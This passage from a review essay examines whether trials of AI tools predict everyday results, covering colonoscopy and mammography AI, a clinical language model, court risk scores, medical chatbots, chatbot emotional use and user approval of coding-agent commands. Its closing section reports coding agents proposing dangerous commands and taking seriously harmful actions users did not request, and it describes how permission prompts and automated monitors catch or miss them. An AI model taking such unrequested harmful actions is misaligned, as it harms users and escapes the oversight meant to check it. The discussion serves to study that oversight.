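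If Amazon put robots first in its largest and busiest warehouses, which might have had more injuries anyway, a simple comparison of sites with and without robots could overstate the robots' effect on injuries. By 2022, the company may also have changed its robots, its targets or the way it recorded injuries. Amazon and the union coalition behind the Strategic Organizing Center both have an interest in the answer, so the university researchers' study deserves more weight than either side's account, although its data end in 2020.

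Burtch and colleagues' finding is also the most useful of these for judging laboratory tests, because it separates the injuries that robots were meant to prevent from the others. A short test could have predicted the drop in severe injuries, since a worker who no longer climbs a ladder can't fall off it. To predict the rise in minor injuries, experimenters would have had to know how fast managers would ask people to work, and keep participants working at that speed long enough to develop a strain injury.

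## Do trials of medical AI predict results in ordinary clinics?

Developers often test medical AI on stored cases and then in randomised trials with patients, and researchers later study it in routine use. Few robots or driving assistants go through all these stages, so it is easier in medicine to see at which stages a promising result holds up. The most closely studied case is AI that helps doctors find growths in the colon. It did well in most randomised trials, but several studies in ordinary clinics found little or no benefit.

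### Mammograms in the laboratory and the clinic

People can perform worse in a laboratory than in ordinary practice. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists read a set of mammograms in a laboratory, including some that each had already read in the clinic. For those mammograms, the researchers compared the radiologists' decisions in the two settings about whether to call women back for more tests. On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic, and they also differed less from one another there.

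Evans and colleagues, by contrast, found that radiologists missed cancers much more often in the clinic than in the laboratory. The choice of cases may explain part of the disagreement. Evans and colleagues added known cancers to the clinic's ordinary work, while Gur and colleagues used cases that the clinic had already dealt with. A clinic is most likely to learn of a cancer if a radiologist called the woman back, so a set of past cases may include too many cancers that the clinic caught. Gur's radiologists may also have taken less care in the laboratory because no patient was waiting for the result. Laboratory error rates can therefore be higher or lower than those in the clinic.

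American regulators first approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998. The program marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to check. In early tests on stored images, it marked many cancers that radiologists had originally missed, so it seemed likely to help in the clinic.

*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton and colleagues, 2007) studied 43 American mammography centres, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection. Those seven then correctly cleared 87.2% of women without cancer, down from 90.2%, and did about 20% more biopsies. The share of cancers they caught rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that increase could have been due to chance.

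Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, examined more than 600,000 later mammograms. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with computer-aided detection and 87.3% without it. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways caught 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it.

Early tests correctly showed that the program could mark missed cancers. But it also marked many harmless spots, and a radiologist who has learned to dismiss most marks will probably dismiss some correct ones. Tests of the program alone could not measure how often that happens.

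### Forty-eight trials of AI in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the colon and removes growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI detection programs analyse the video as the doctor works and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

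*Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) pooled 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients. The three programs with the best evidence increased the detection rate by a relative 15% to 26%. The detection rate was higher with AI than without in 42 of the 48 trials, which would be extremely unlikely if AI made no difference.

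*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes an earlier analysis of 44 trials, in which AI raised the average detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. In some of these trials, doctors examined each patient twice in a row to find out what the first examination had missed. It had missed 35.3% of adenomas without AI and 16.1% with it.

These trials took place in hospitals with real patients, so they were much closer to ordinary use than a test on stored images. But the doctors knew they were in a trial, and many of the trials were in academic centres.

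### Results from everyday practice

Two trials designed to resemble everyday work found almost no benefit. Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024), in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, compared colonoscopies with and without AI at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada. The detection rate was 38.4% with AI and 37.7% without. Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, ran a similar trial in five German practices and found rates of 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without.

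Both trials were too small to be conclusive, partly because their planners had relied on the first published results. Maas and colleagues had expected AI to raise the rate from 18% to 27%, and Lux and colleagues had planned to detect a gain of 9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was −7.8 to 9.3 points in the first trial and −4.5 to 7.7 in the second. A simple pooling of the two gives a gain of 1.3 points, with an interval from about −3.7 to 6.3. This is evidence against a gain of 8 points in these clinics, but not against a smaller but still worthwhile one. Lux and colleagues estimated that detecting an effect as small as theirs would take more than 6,000 patients in each group.

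In another trial in routine practice, Seager and colleagues tested AI at 12 British centres and got a very different result. Detection rates were 56.6% with AI and 48.4% without it, calculated from the counts that Shinozaki and colleagues list for the trial. The benefit evidently doesn't always disappear in everyday settings.

In *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023) studied what happened when a hospital at Stanford simply made AI available. They installed it in the largest outpatient unit for three months, gave doctors the standard training and did not tell them any hypothesis. Doctors used it in 97% of eligible colonoscopies. The 24 doctors in the analysis found adenomas in 40.1% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies, compared with 41.8% of an equal number of colonoscopies before the AI was installed.

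This looks like a slight decline, but the researchers also adjusted for changes at five other units that had no AI. After this adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 1.14 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.56). The average gain in the pooled trials corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.39:

(0.447/0.553) / (0.367/0.633) ≈ 1.39

That is within the Stanford interval, so the study is compatible with no benefit and also with the full benefit found in trials.

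Patel and colleagues' pooled analysis of eight non-randomised studies is similarly inconclusive. They concluded that AI fails to improve detection in the real world, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Falls Short in Real-World Practice*. The average detection rate was 44% with AI and 38% without it, a ratio of 1.11 with an interval from 0.97 to 1.28. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 6-point gain might be due to chance, but this does not show that AI has no effect.

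The most favourable before-and-after result comes from a small rural hospital in Washington State, where two general surgeons and a family doctor performed the colonoscopies. Claassen, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection*, found that the detection rate rose from 30.1% to 35.8% after the hospital received donated AI equipment. The AI may not explain the whole increase, because the three doctors also gained experience over the three and a half years of the study, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors had spent looking for polyps before they had the AI.

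| Evidence | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 44 randomised trials, pooled | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Randomised, hospitals in Europe and Canada (Maas and colleagues) | 37.7% | 38.4% |
| Randomised, German private practices (Lux and colleagues) | 32.9% | 34.5% |
| Randomised, British routine practice (Seager and colleagues) | 48.4% | 56.6% |
| Before and after, Stanford (Ladabaum and colleagues) | 41.8% | 40.1% |
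| Before and after, rural hospital (Claassen and colleagues) | 30.1% | 35.8% |
| Eight non-randomised studies, pooled (Patel and colleagues) | 38% | 44% |

AI probably helps less in ordinary clinics than in the average trial, and its effect there is much harder to predict. The evidence is too weak to say that the benefit disappears.

### Why the benefit might shrink

Doctors can see whether the AI is on, so researchers can't blind them. Ladabaum and colleagues suggest that doctors in the trials may have examined the colon more carefully when using AI, because they knew what the trial was about. *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial* (Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues, 2024) adds that the doctors who performed the colonoscopies were often trial authors.

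Being watched should make doctors more careful in both groups, so it would exaggerate the benefit of AI in trials only if they tried harder with it than without it. One sign of extra effort would be more time spent withdrawing the camera, which is when doctors look for polyps. In a Taiwanese trial, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that doctors took an average of 9.1 minutes with AI and 8.3 without it (*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*). In the trials by Maas and Lux, which found little benefit, the times were almost equal.

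However, Shinozaki and colleagues repeated their analysis using only trials in which the time did not differ significantly, and the benefit remained about the same, so extra time is unlikely to explain most of it. The trials can't rule out that doctors looked harder without taking longer, for example by flattening more of the colon's folds.

Another explanation, supported by several studies, is that skilled doctors have little room to improve. In Taiwan, less experienced doctors had a detection rate of 58.0% with AI and 47.9% without it. For senior doctors, the rates calculated from the counts were 58.7% and 55.4%. In Germany, the doctors with the lowest detection rates gained about 6 percentage points and the others gained about 1, but the numbers were too small to show that this difference was real.

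Differences in doctors' skill probably explain some of the variation between clinics, but not why AI seems to do worse outside trials. If the main problem were that skilled doctors have little room to improve, trainees should benefit much more than average. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) pooled five trials in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* and found a relative gain of 17%, about the same as in trials of doctors in general. In the Danish trial described in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, experts' detection rate rose from 47.3% to 59.9%, while less experienced doctors had no significant gain. At Stanford, AI did not substantially narrow the gap between the doctors with the lowest and highest detection rates.

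Doctors might also ignore the alerts. Rex's *Another Real-World U.S. Trial of Computer-Aided Detection Fails to Impress* describes a survey of American doctors in which 82% complained of too many false positives and 58% found the AI distracting. Watkins and colleagues surveyed the Stanford doctors and found that 57% had turned off the AI's sound. But most of the Stanford doctors were enthusiastic about AI, and 81% trusted it to detect polyps on the screen, so general distrust can't explain the result.

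The Stanford doctors were also poor judges of whether the AI had helped. Before they learned the results, 43% believed it had improved their overall performance, though only 10% thought it had found a clinically meaningful number of polyps they had missed. A clinic relying on its doctors' impressions could keep paying for a program that made no difference.

A more worrying possibility is automation complacency. AI can mark a polyp only if the camera passes over it, and a doctor who counts on the AI may expose the colon's surface less thoroughly. Ladabaum and colleagues raise this possibility, and Stanford doctors with higher detection rates were more likely to believe it had happened. However, almost half of the doctors thought the AI had made them concentrate more on exposing the surface. Researchers could settle this by having experts score video of the same doctors working with and without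 AI. The videos would also show how often doctors dismissed correct alerts.

Differences between patients also affect results. In Taiwan, AI significantly raised the detection rate only among people whose stool test had found hidden blood (65.3% with AI, 57.4% without). But HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate* describes a trial of 3,213 people with positive stool tests in which AI had no such effect. These differences are a bigger problem for before-and-after studies, because a change in who comes to the clinic can raise or lower the detection rate even if the AI has no effect.

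None of these explanations fits all the results, many of which may be due to chance. The simplest explanation is that the benefit varies with the program, the doctors and the patients, and that the first trials happened to find large gains. A hospital deciding whether to buy AI should treat the average benefit in the trials as an optimistic forecast and measure its own results, ideally by switching the AI on and off on randomly chosen days.

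### When the AI is switched off

Four Polish centres switched AI on and off by date, and the results suggested that using AI might make doctors worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors who began using AI in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

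Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. They also point out that a randomised trial covering only the months after the AI arrived would show a gain of 2.9 percentage points, because the adenoma detection rate in those months was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it. Yet the doctors had a higher detection rate before they started using AI.

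The 25.3% detection rate with AI is also a reason to doubt that loss of skill fully explains the drop in detection without AI. Budzyń and colleagues report that this AI program increased detection by about 20% in relative terms in an earlier trial. If nothing else had changed, it should have raised the rate from 28.4% to about 34%. Detection was therefore lower than expected both with and without AI, so something may have affected all colonoscopies.

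One possible explanation is the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the centres introduced AI to 1,382 afterwards. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have hurried because they were busier. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but had no record of how long the doctors spent looking for polyps.

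Some of the decline may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centres with the highest detection rates before they introduced AI had the largest drops. Still, the rate fell at all four centres. Complacency could also have reduced detection while the AI was on. The study gives a good reason to investigate loss of skill, but it can't establish that AI caused it.

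The Taiwanese trial partly tests the idea that AI lowers results in the control groups. If doctors got worse at working without AI as the trial went on, the control group's detection rate should have fallen. It was 52.9% in the first half and 53.7% in the second. However, this comparison would not show a decline that happened in the first few weeks.

A larger follow-up in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because this did not require laboratory analysis of the polyps.

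| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the only significant gain was among less experienced doctors while they were using AI. That gain did not clearly last once the AI was removed, so the AI seems to have helped them without teaching them much.

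The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. When researchers measured their work without AI, the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish study is the better guide for a clinic whose AI is sometimes unavailable, and the Norwegian study for a clinic that gives it up. The Norwegian count also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would not show a decline in finding them.

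Other evidence is sparse. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, though doctors may have improved with experience in that time. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, identified only the Polish study as direct evidence of skill loss.

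### More adenomas or fewer cancers?

Doctors look for adenomas to prevent cancer. Those with higher detection rates have fewer patients who develop cancer between colonoscopies. Shinozaki and colleagues cite an estimate that each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate is associated with 3% fewer such cancers.

An AI program that adds 8 points to the adenoma detection rate won't necessarily prevent about a quarter of these cancers. A doctor who finds more adenomas without AI is probably more thorough in general, and so finds more of the dangerous ones too. But AI may raise the detection rate mainly by pointing out tiny adenomas, most of which would never have caused harm. The rate may therefore stop being a good measure of protection against cancer once AI helps to raise it, which is a question of construct validity.

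So far, the extra growths found with AI seem to be mostly small. In Taiwan, AI significantly increased detection only of adenomas of 5 mm or less. In the trial of 3,213 people, doctors found advanced growths, the kind most likely to become cancer, in 34.8% of patients when using AI and 34.6% without it. Altal and colleagues also found that trainees detected no more advanced adenomas with AI, though there were few cases. More patients in Taiwan's AI group qualified for earlier repeat colonoscopies under American guidelines, which is a drawback if the extra adenomas were harmless.

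According to the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, large studies such as ACCEPT, which included the Polish centres, will be needed to show whether AI reduces cancer and deaths. Until then, even a trial that perfectly predicts how many adenomas doctors find in ordinary clinics can't show how much safer AI makes patients.

### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

Newer AI for mammograms has done much better than the programs Fenton and Lehman studied. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women in a public screening programme to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI estimated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk.

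Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. With AI, false alarms were about as common and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. Finding more cancers might not help women if the extra ones were harmless, so in 2026 Gommers and colleagues reported how many women were diagnosed with cancer between screenings. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it. AI was not clearly worse, which is what the trial was designed to test, but the difference could be due to chance.

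Radiologists in ordinary clinics also found more cancers when they used AI. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) studied more than 460,000 women in Germany's screening programme. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not. They chose when to use it, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one, although the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

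Better software probably explains part of the improvement over the old programs. The Swedish trial also tested a complete procedure for reading mammograms, including who read which images, in the kind of screening programme that would adopt it, so there was less to change between the trial and ordinary use. The result may not carry over to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and there is no second reading for AI to replace.

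### A language model in Nairobi clinics

Most tests of language models as medical advisers use written cases, in which someone has already chosen the relevant facts. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025) tested one during real appointments at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. The program checked clinicians' notes as they worked and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it detected, but clinicians were free to disagree.

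The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records. Clinicians with access to the language model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. This is good evidence that a language model can help busy clinicians in addition to solving written cases.

The study is weaker evidence that patients got healthier. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many patients later said they were not feeling better. Reviewers judged care from the written record, and the program prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the apparent errors in the group without the program may have been sensible decisions that the clinician did not explain. Penda and OpenAI, which supplied the language model, ran the study together, and both had an interest in a good result.

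Installing the program was not enough at Penda, where clinicians at first often left serious warnings unresolved. Penda responded by coaching them and tracking how they used the program. Ladabaum and colleagues deliberately did neither at Stanford. Another chain of clinics that bought the program Penda used, but did not coach its clinicians, might get a result closer to Stanford's.

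## Do experiments on AI advice predict everyday reliance on it?

Researchers have run many experiments, most of them short and online, to measure how well people tell good AI advice from bad. The results predict some of what people do with risk scores in court, with chatbots and with programming tools. But they predict the direction of an effect more often than its size, and in many cases nobody has measured the size in everyday use.

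### Judging a case twice

In the usual experiment, called a judge-advisor design, a participant judges a case, sees the AI's advice and then judges the case again. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used three such tasks with 348 online workers. In one, participants read eight facts about a real American defendant, such as age, race and number of earlier offences, and predicted whether the person would reoffend within two years. They then saw predictions from one or more AI models, each with a short explanation. To show they had read the explanation, they had to pick out the facts it relied on before answering again. The researchers chose models that were right in exactly 35 of 50 test cases.

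Suppose someone judges 100 cases this way, and the AI is right in 70 of them. The numbers in this table are invented.

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. The simplest way to measure them is to look only at the final answers. This person gave a wrong final answer in 18 of the 30 cases with wrong advice, an over-reliance rate of 60%, and in 10 of the 70 cases with right advice, an under-reliance rate of 14%.

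However, in 10 of those 18 cases the person was already wrong before seeing any advice, so the AI didn't mislead them. In the 20 cases where the person started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, the person switched to the AI's answer 8 times (40%). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the simpler approach and ten took the first answer into account. Two experiments could therefore observe identical behaviour and report very different amounts of over-reliance.

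The person in the example got 72 answers right, slightly more than they would have got alone (65) or by always following the AI (70). But *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that real participants working with AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone.

The second way of counting requires people to give an answer before they see the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments had some version of this step. But answering first may change how people use the advice. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people made the best decisions when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the algorithm's. In everyday use, people often see the AI's answer first, so the standard experiment probably underestimates how often they accept wrong advice.

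Seven of the 22 experiments simulated the AI, which lets researchers decide when it makes a mistake. But a real system's mistakes may be much harder to spot than invented ones. Mistakes are also very common in these experiments, as in the laboratory studies of complacency. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice that was wrong a quarter of the time, and Tsuchiya and Baba's models were wrong even more often. Raees and Papangelis add that few researchers have studied how reliance develops over time.

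### Predicting the AI instead of using it

Some researchers ask participants to predict what the AI will decide rather than make a decision themselves. They assume that people who understand a system will also use it well. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from this substitute task carry over to real decisions.

Two experiments used 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. In the first, 183 people predicted what a simulated AI would answer. In the second, people gave their own answers while seeing the AI's recommendation. The AI's explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised, and 65 people in the second experiment saw both kinds.

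On the substitute task, 62% of people preferred the AI that showed similar meals, but when people made their own decisions, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients. A designer who relied on the substitute task would therefore have misjudged what users wanted. Users' preferences were also a poor guide to how well they did. When the AI was wrong, people who saw similar meals still answered correctly 63% of the time, compared with only 48% for people who saw a list of ingredients.

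On the substitute task, people happened to prefer the explanation that made errors easier to catch, but they predicted the AI equally well with both explanations, so their accuracy scores did not show which one made errors easier to catch.

Buçinca and colleagues also had 11 people make the decisions in person while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as on the substitute task. The researchers suspect that talking made people think harder about the explanations. These participants were mostly graduate students, which could also explain the difference. But if the researchers are right, thinking aloud, a standard method for studying how people use a system, can change how they use it.

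Participants still made the "real" decisions in a ten-minute online quiz with a simulated AI, and they did not have to eat the food. The study is good evidence that results can change between two similar laboratory tasks, and both tasks differ much more from daily life than from each other.

### Risk scores in court

Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen studied how online workers used such scores to make their own predictions about defendants. The workers predicted less accurately than the score, even when they could see it. They also judged their own accuracy poorly, and Buçinca and colleagues report that the more confident workers did worse. Seeing the score led workers to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants.

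If judges behaved like these participants, scores would change their decisions, but the decisions would still be less accurate than the scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examined what happened when Virginia judges began using risk scores in sentencing. The scores affected sentences. In a 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones. But the researchers could not detect any improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

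One reason was that judges often departed from the recommendations in a consistent way. They were lenient towards young defendants, who tend to have high scores because young people reoffend more. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they seem less to blame.

This leniency would count as under-reliance in a laboratory experiment, where the only right answer is whether the defendant reoffends. But a judge sentencing a 19-year-old also has to consider how much punishment the crime deserves. An experiment that treats every departure from a good prediction as a mistake therefore lacks construct validity, because it doesn't measure good sentencing.

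The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported by Imai and colleagues in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023). The trial covered about 1,900 cases and randomised whether the judge received a risk score before setting the conditions of a defendant's release before trial. The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Unlike in Green and Chen's experiment, they also had little effect on racial differences in the decisions.

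Ben-Michael and colleagues later used data from this trial to compare the judge's decisions with the algorithm's, in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024). The algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw the score. Green and Chen found the opposite with online workers. Judges have experience and can read the case file and listen to the lawyers, while the workers had only a short profile.

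The laboratory experiments therefore correctly predicted that scores can change decisions, at least in Virginia, and that giving people a score may not produce the expected benefit. Their results on whether the person or the algorithm is more accurate did not hold, at least in Wisconsin. An effect that was clear among online workers was almost absent in the Wisconsin trial, although we can't compare the sizes precisely because the online workers made predictions and the judges set sentences or conditions of release.

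Short experiments also missed how the effect faded. In their 2019 version, Stevenson and Doleac reported that Virginia's judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In Kentucky, a 2011 law required judges to consider risk scores when setting bail. Stevenson found that they changed their decisions at first but gradually returned to their old habits (discussed in Stevenson and Doleac, 2018).

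Judges relied less on risk scores over time, although some drivers seem to rely more on driving assistants as the weeks pass. This is probably because a driving assistant saves effort on every trip, while a risk score gives the judge one more thing to read. If so, experimenters trying to predict whether reliance will grow should consider how much work the advice saves as well as its accuracy.

### Medical questions from the public

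In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues tested whether language models, which do very well on medical exams, also help people decide when to see a doctor. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some participants used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

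When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. On both measures, people using the models did no better than the control group.

In the conversations, people left out details that the model needed and didn't always recognise its correct suggestions. The clinicians in Nairobi, who did benefit from a language model, already knew which details to write down.

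Developers sometimes try to save money by having a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues also tried this, but their results with simulated patients did not predict the failures they had seen with people. A simulated patient probably describes its symptoms more completely than a person who doesn't know which ones matter.

The models' own scores therefore failed to predict how much people would benefit, or even whether they would. But Bean and colleagues' study is also an experiment, and its participants weren't ill. Someone with a real stomach ache can answer questions about it that a written description doesn't cover, and has a much stronger reason to read the reply carefully. They may also be frightened and in a hurry. The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. To check the results against everyday use, researchers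 would need to know what was wrong with the people who asked a chatbot for help, which the company that runs the chatbot rarely finds out.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

One study of the emotional effects of chatbots directly compares a trial with ordinary use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and MIT, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) combined a four-week randomised trial with data from ChatGPT's ordinary users. They used software to find emotional cues, such as affectionate language, without anyone having to read the conversations, and surveyed more than 4,000 users.

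*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the trial had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

Results for heavy users were similar in the trial and in ordinary use. In the trial, people who spent the most time with ChatGPT became more emotionally dependent on it and socialised less. In ordinary use, the heaviest users of its voice mode showed more emotional cues and were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. In both settings, a small number of people accounted for a large share of the emotional conversations.

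This agreement is weaker evidence of harm than it may seem. The researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, but people chose how much time to spend beyond the required five minutes. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, which would produce the same pattern in the trial and in ordinary use. The strength of the pattern is also hard to compare between the two, because the trial measured dependence with detailed questionnaires, while the data from ordinary use came mainly from conversations and a short survey.

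The two sources gave different results for voice. In ordinary use, most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. The trial's results were mixed, and ChatGPT's own messages contained emotional cues more often in text than in either voice. The results probably differ because, in ordinary use, people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak rather than type. If so, the trial is better evidence of how voice affects people, but the data from ordinary use better predict what a company will see if it offers voice. The novelty of voice may also have affected the trial's results, since nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode.

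Fang and colleagues' trial is a poor guide to how much people would use a chatbot if nobody asked them to. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the required minimum, and those who finished received $100. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who signed up completed the study, so many of those who found the conversations boring or upsetting may have dropped out. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Participants were slightly less lonely at the end and socialised slightly less, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

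Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 heavy users for up to three months. Most showed little change in how emotional their conversations were, though a few users' conversations became more emotional and others' became less so. But these people were already heavy users when the researchers began to follow them, so the data would not show any earlier change. The same is true of Tesla owners who get cameras only after they have settled into a routine.

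### Approving a coding agent's actions

Coding agents are AI programs that write software and run commands on the user's computer. A command can delete files or publish a password, so many agents ask for permission before they act. Users of Claude Code, a popular coding agent, average 20 hours a week with it, according to its maker, Anthropic. That is more than a hundred times as long as Buçinca and colleagues' participants spent with a simulated AI.

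Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users more often let an AI agent act without asking for any approval, but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act this way in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for beginners.

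Anthropic thinks the interruptions point to skilled supervision, because experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. This is plausible, even though the rise in automatic approval looks like complacency. Approving every command is tedious, and someone who does it may notice less than someone who watches the overall direction of the work.

But the interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they seem. Only 32% of them were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and another 17% were because it was slow or doing too much. Users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt the agent to stop it, while those who approve each command can refuse one instead. Experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks. If a beginner's turn contained 5 actions and an experienced user's contained 15 (both invented numbers), a rise in interruptions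 from 5% to 9% of turns would be a fall from 1% to 0.6% of actions.

The comparison is also partly between different people. It includes only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. People who use the agent that often may have trusted it more from the start.

To show complacency, researchers need to know whether people miss dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that tested this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

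This is a very low rate, and the decline within a session resembles results from older experiments on complacency. But the testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. They had little to lose by approving a dangerous command, and some may have assumed, correctly, that it could do no harm. A developer whose own work is at risk might be more careful. On the other hand, dangerous commands in real use are probably much rarer than one per session, so the prevalence effect should lead people to miss a larger share of them.

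Anthropic was also promoting its own product. The same announcement introduced "auto mode" as the default for most individual and team plans. In this mode, software rather than the user reviews the agent's actions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

A high approval rate for an agent's permission requests is weak evidence of carelessness unless we know how many requests deserved a refusal. Anthropic cites users' 97% approval rate as evidence that ordinary users are careless too, but if one in a thousand requests were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, so they evidently don't approve everything.

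Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment, but the gap was much smaller. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how often either kind of session leads to harm. It also depends on what the safety systems flag and who chooses auto mode.

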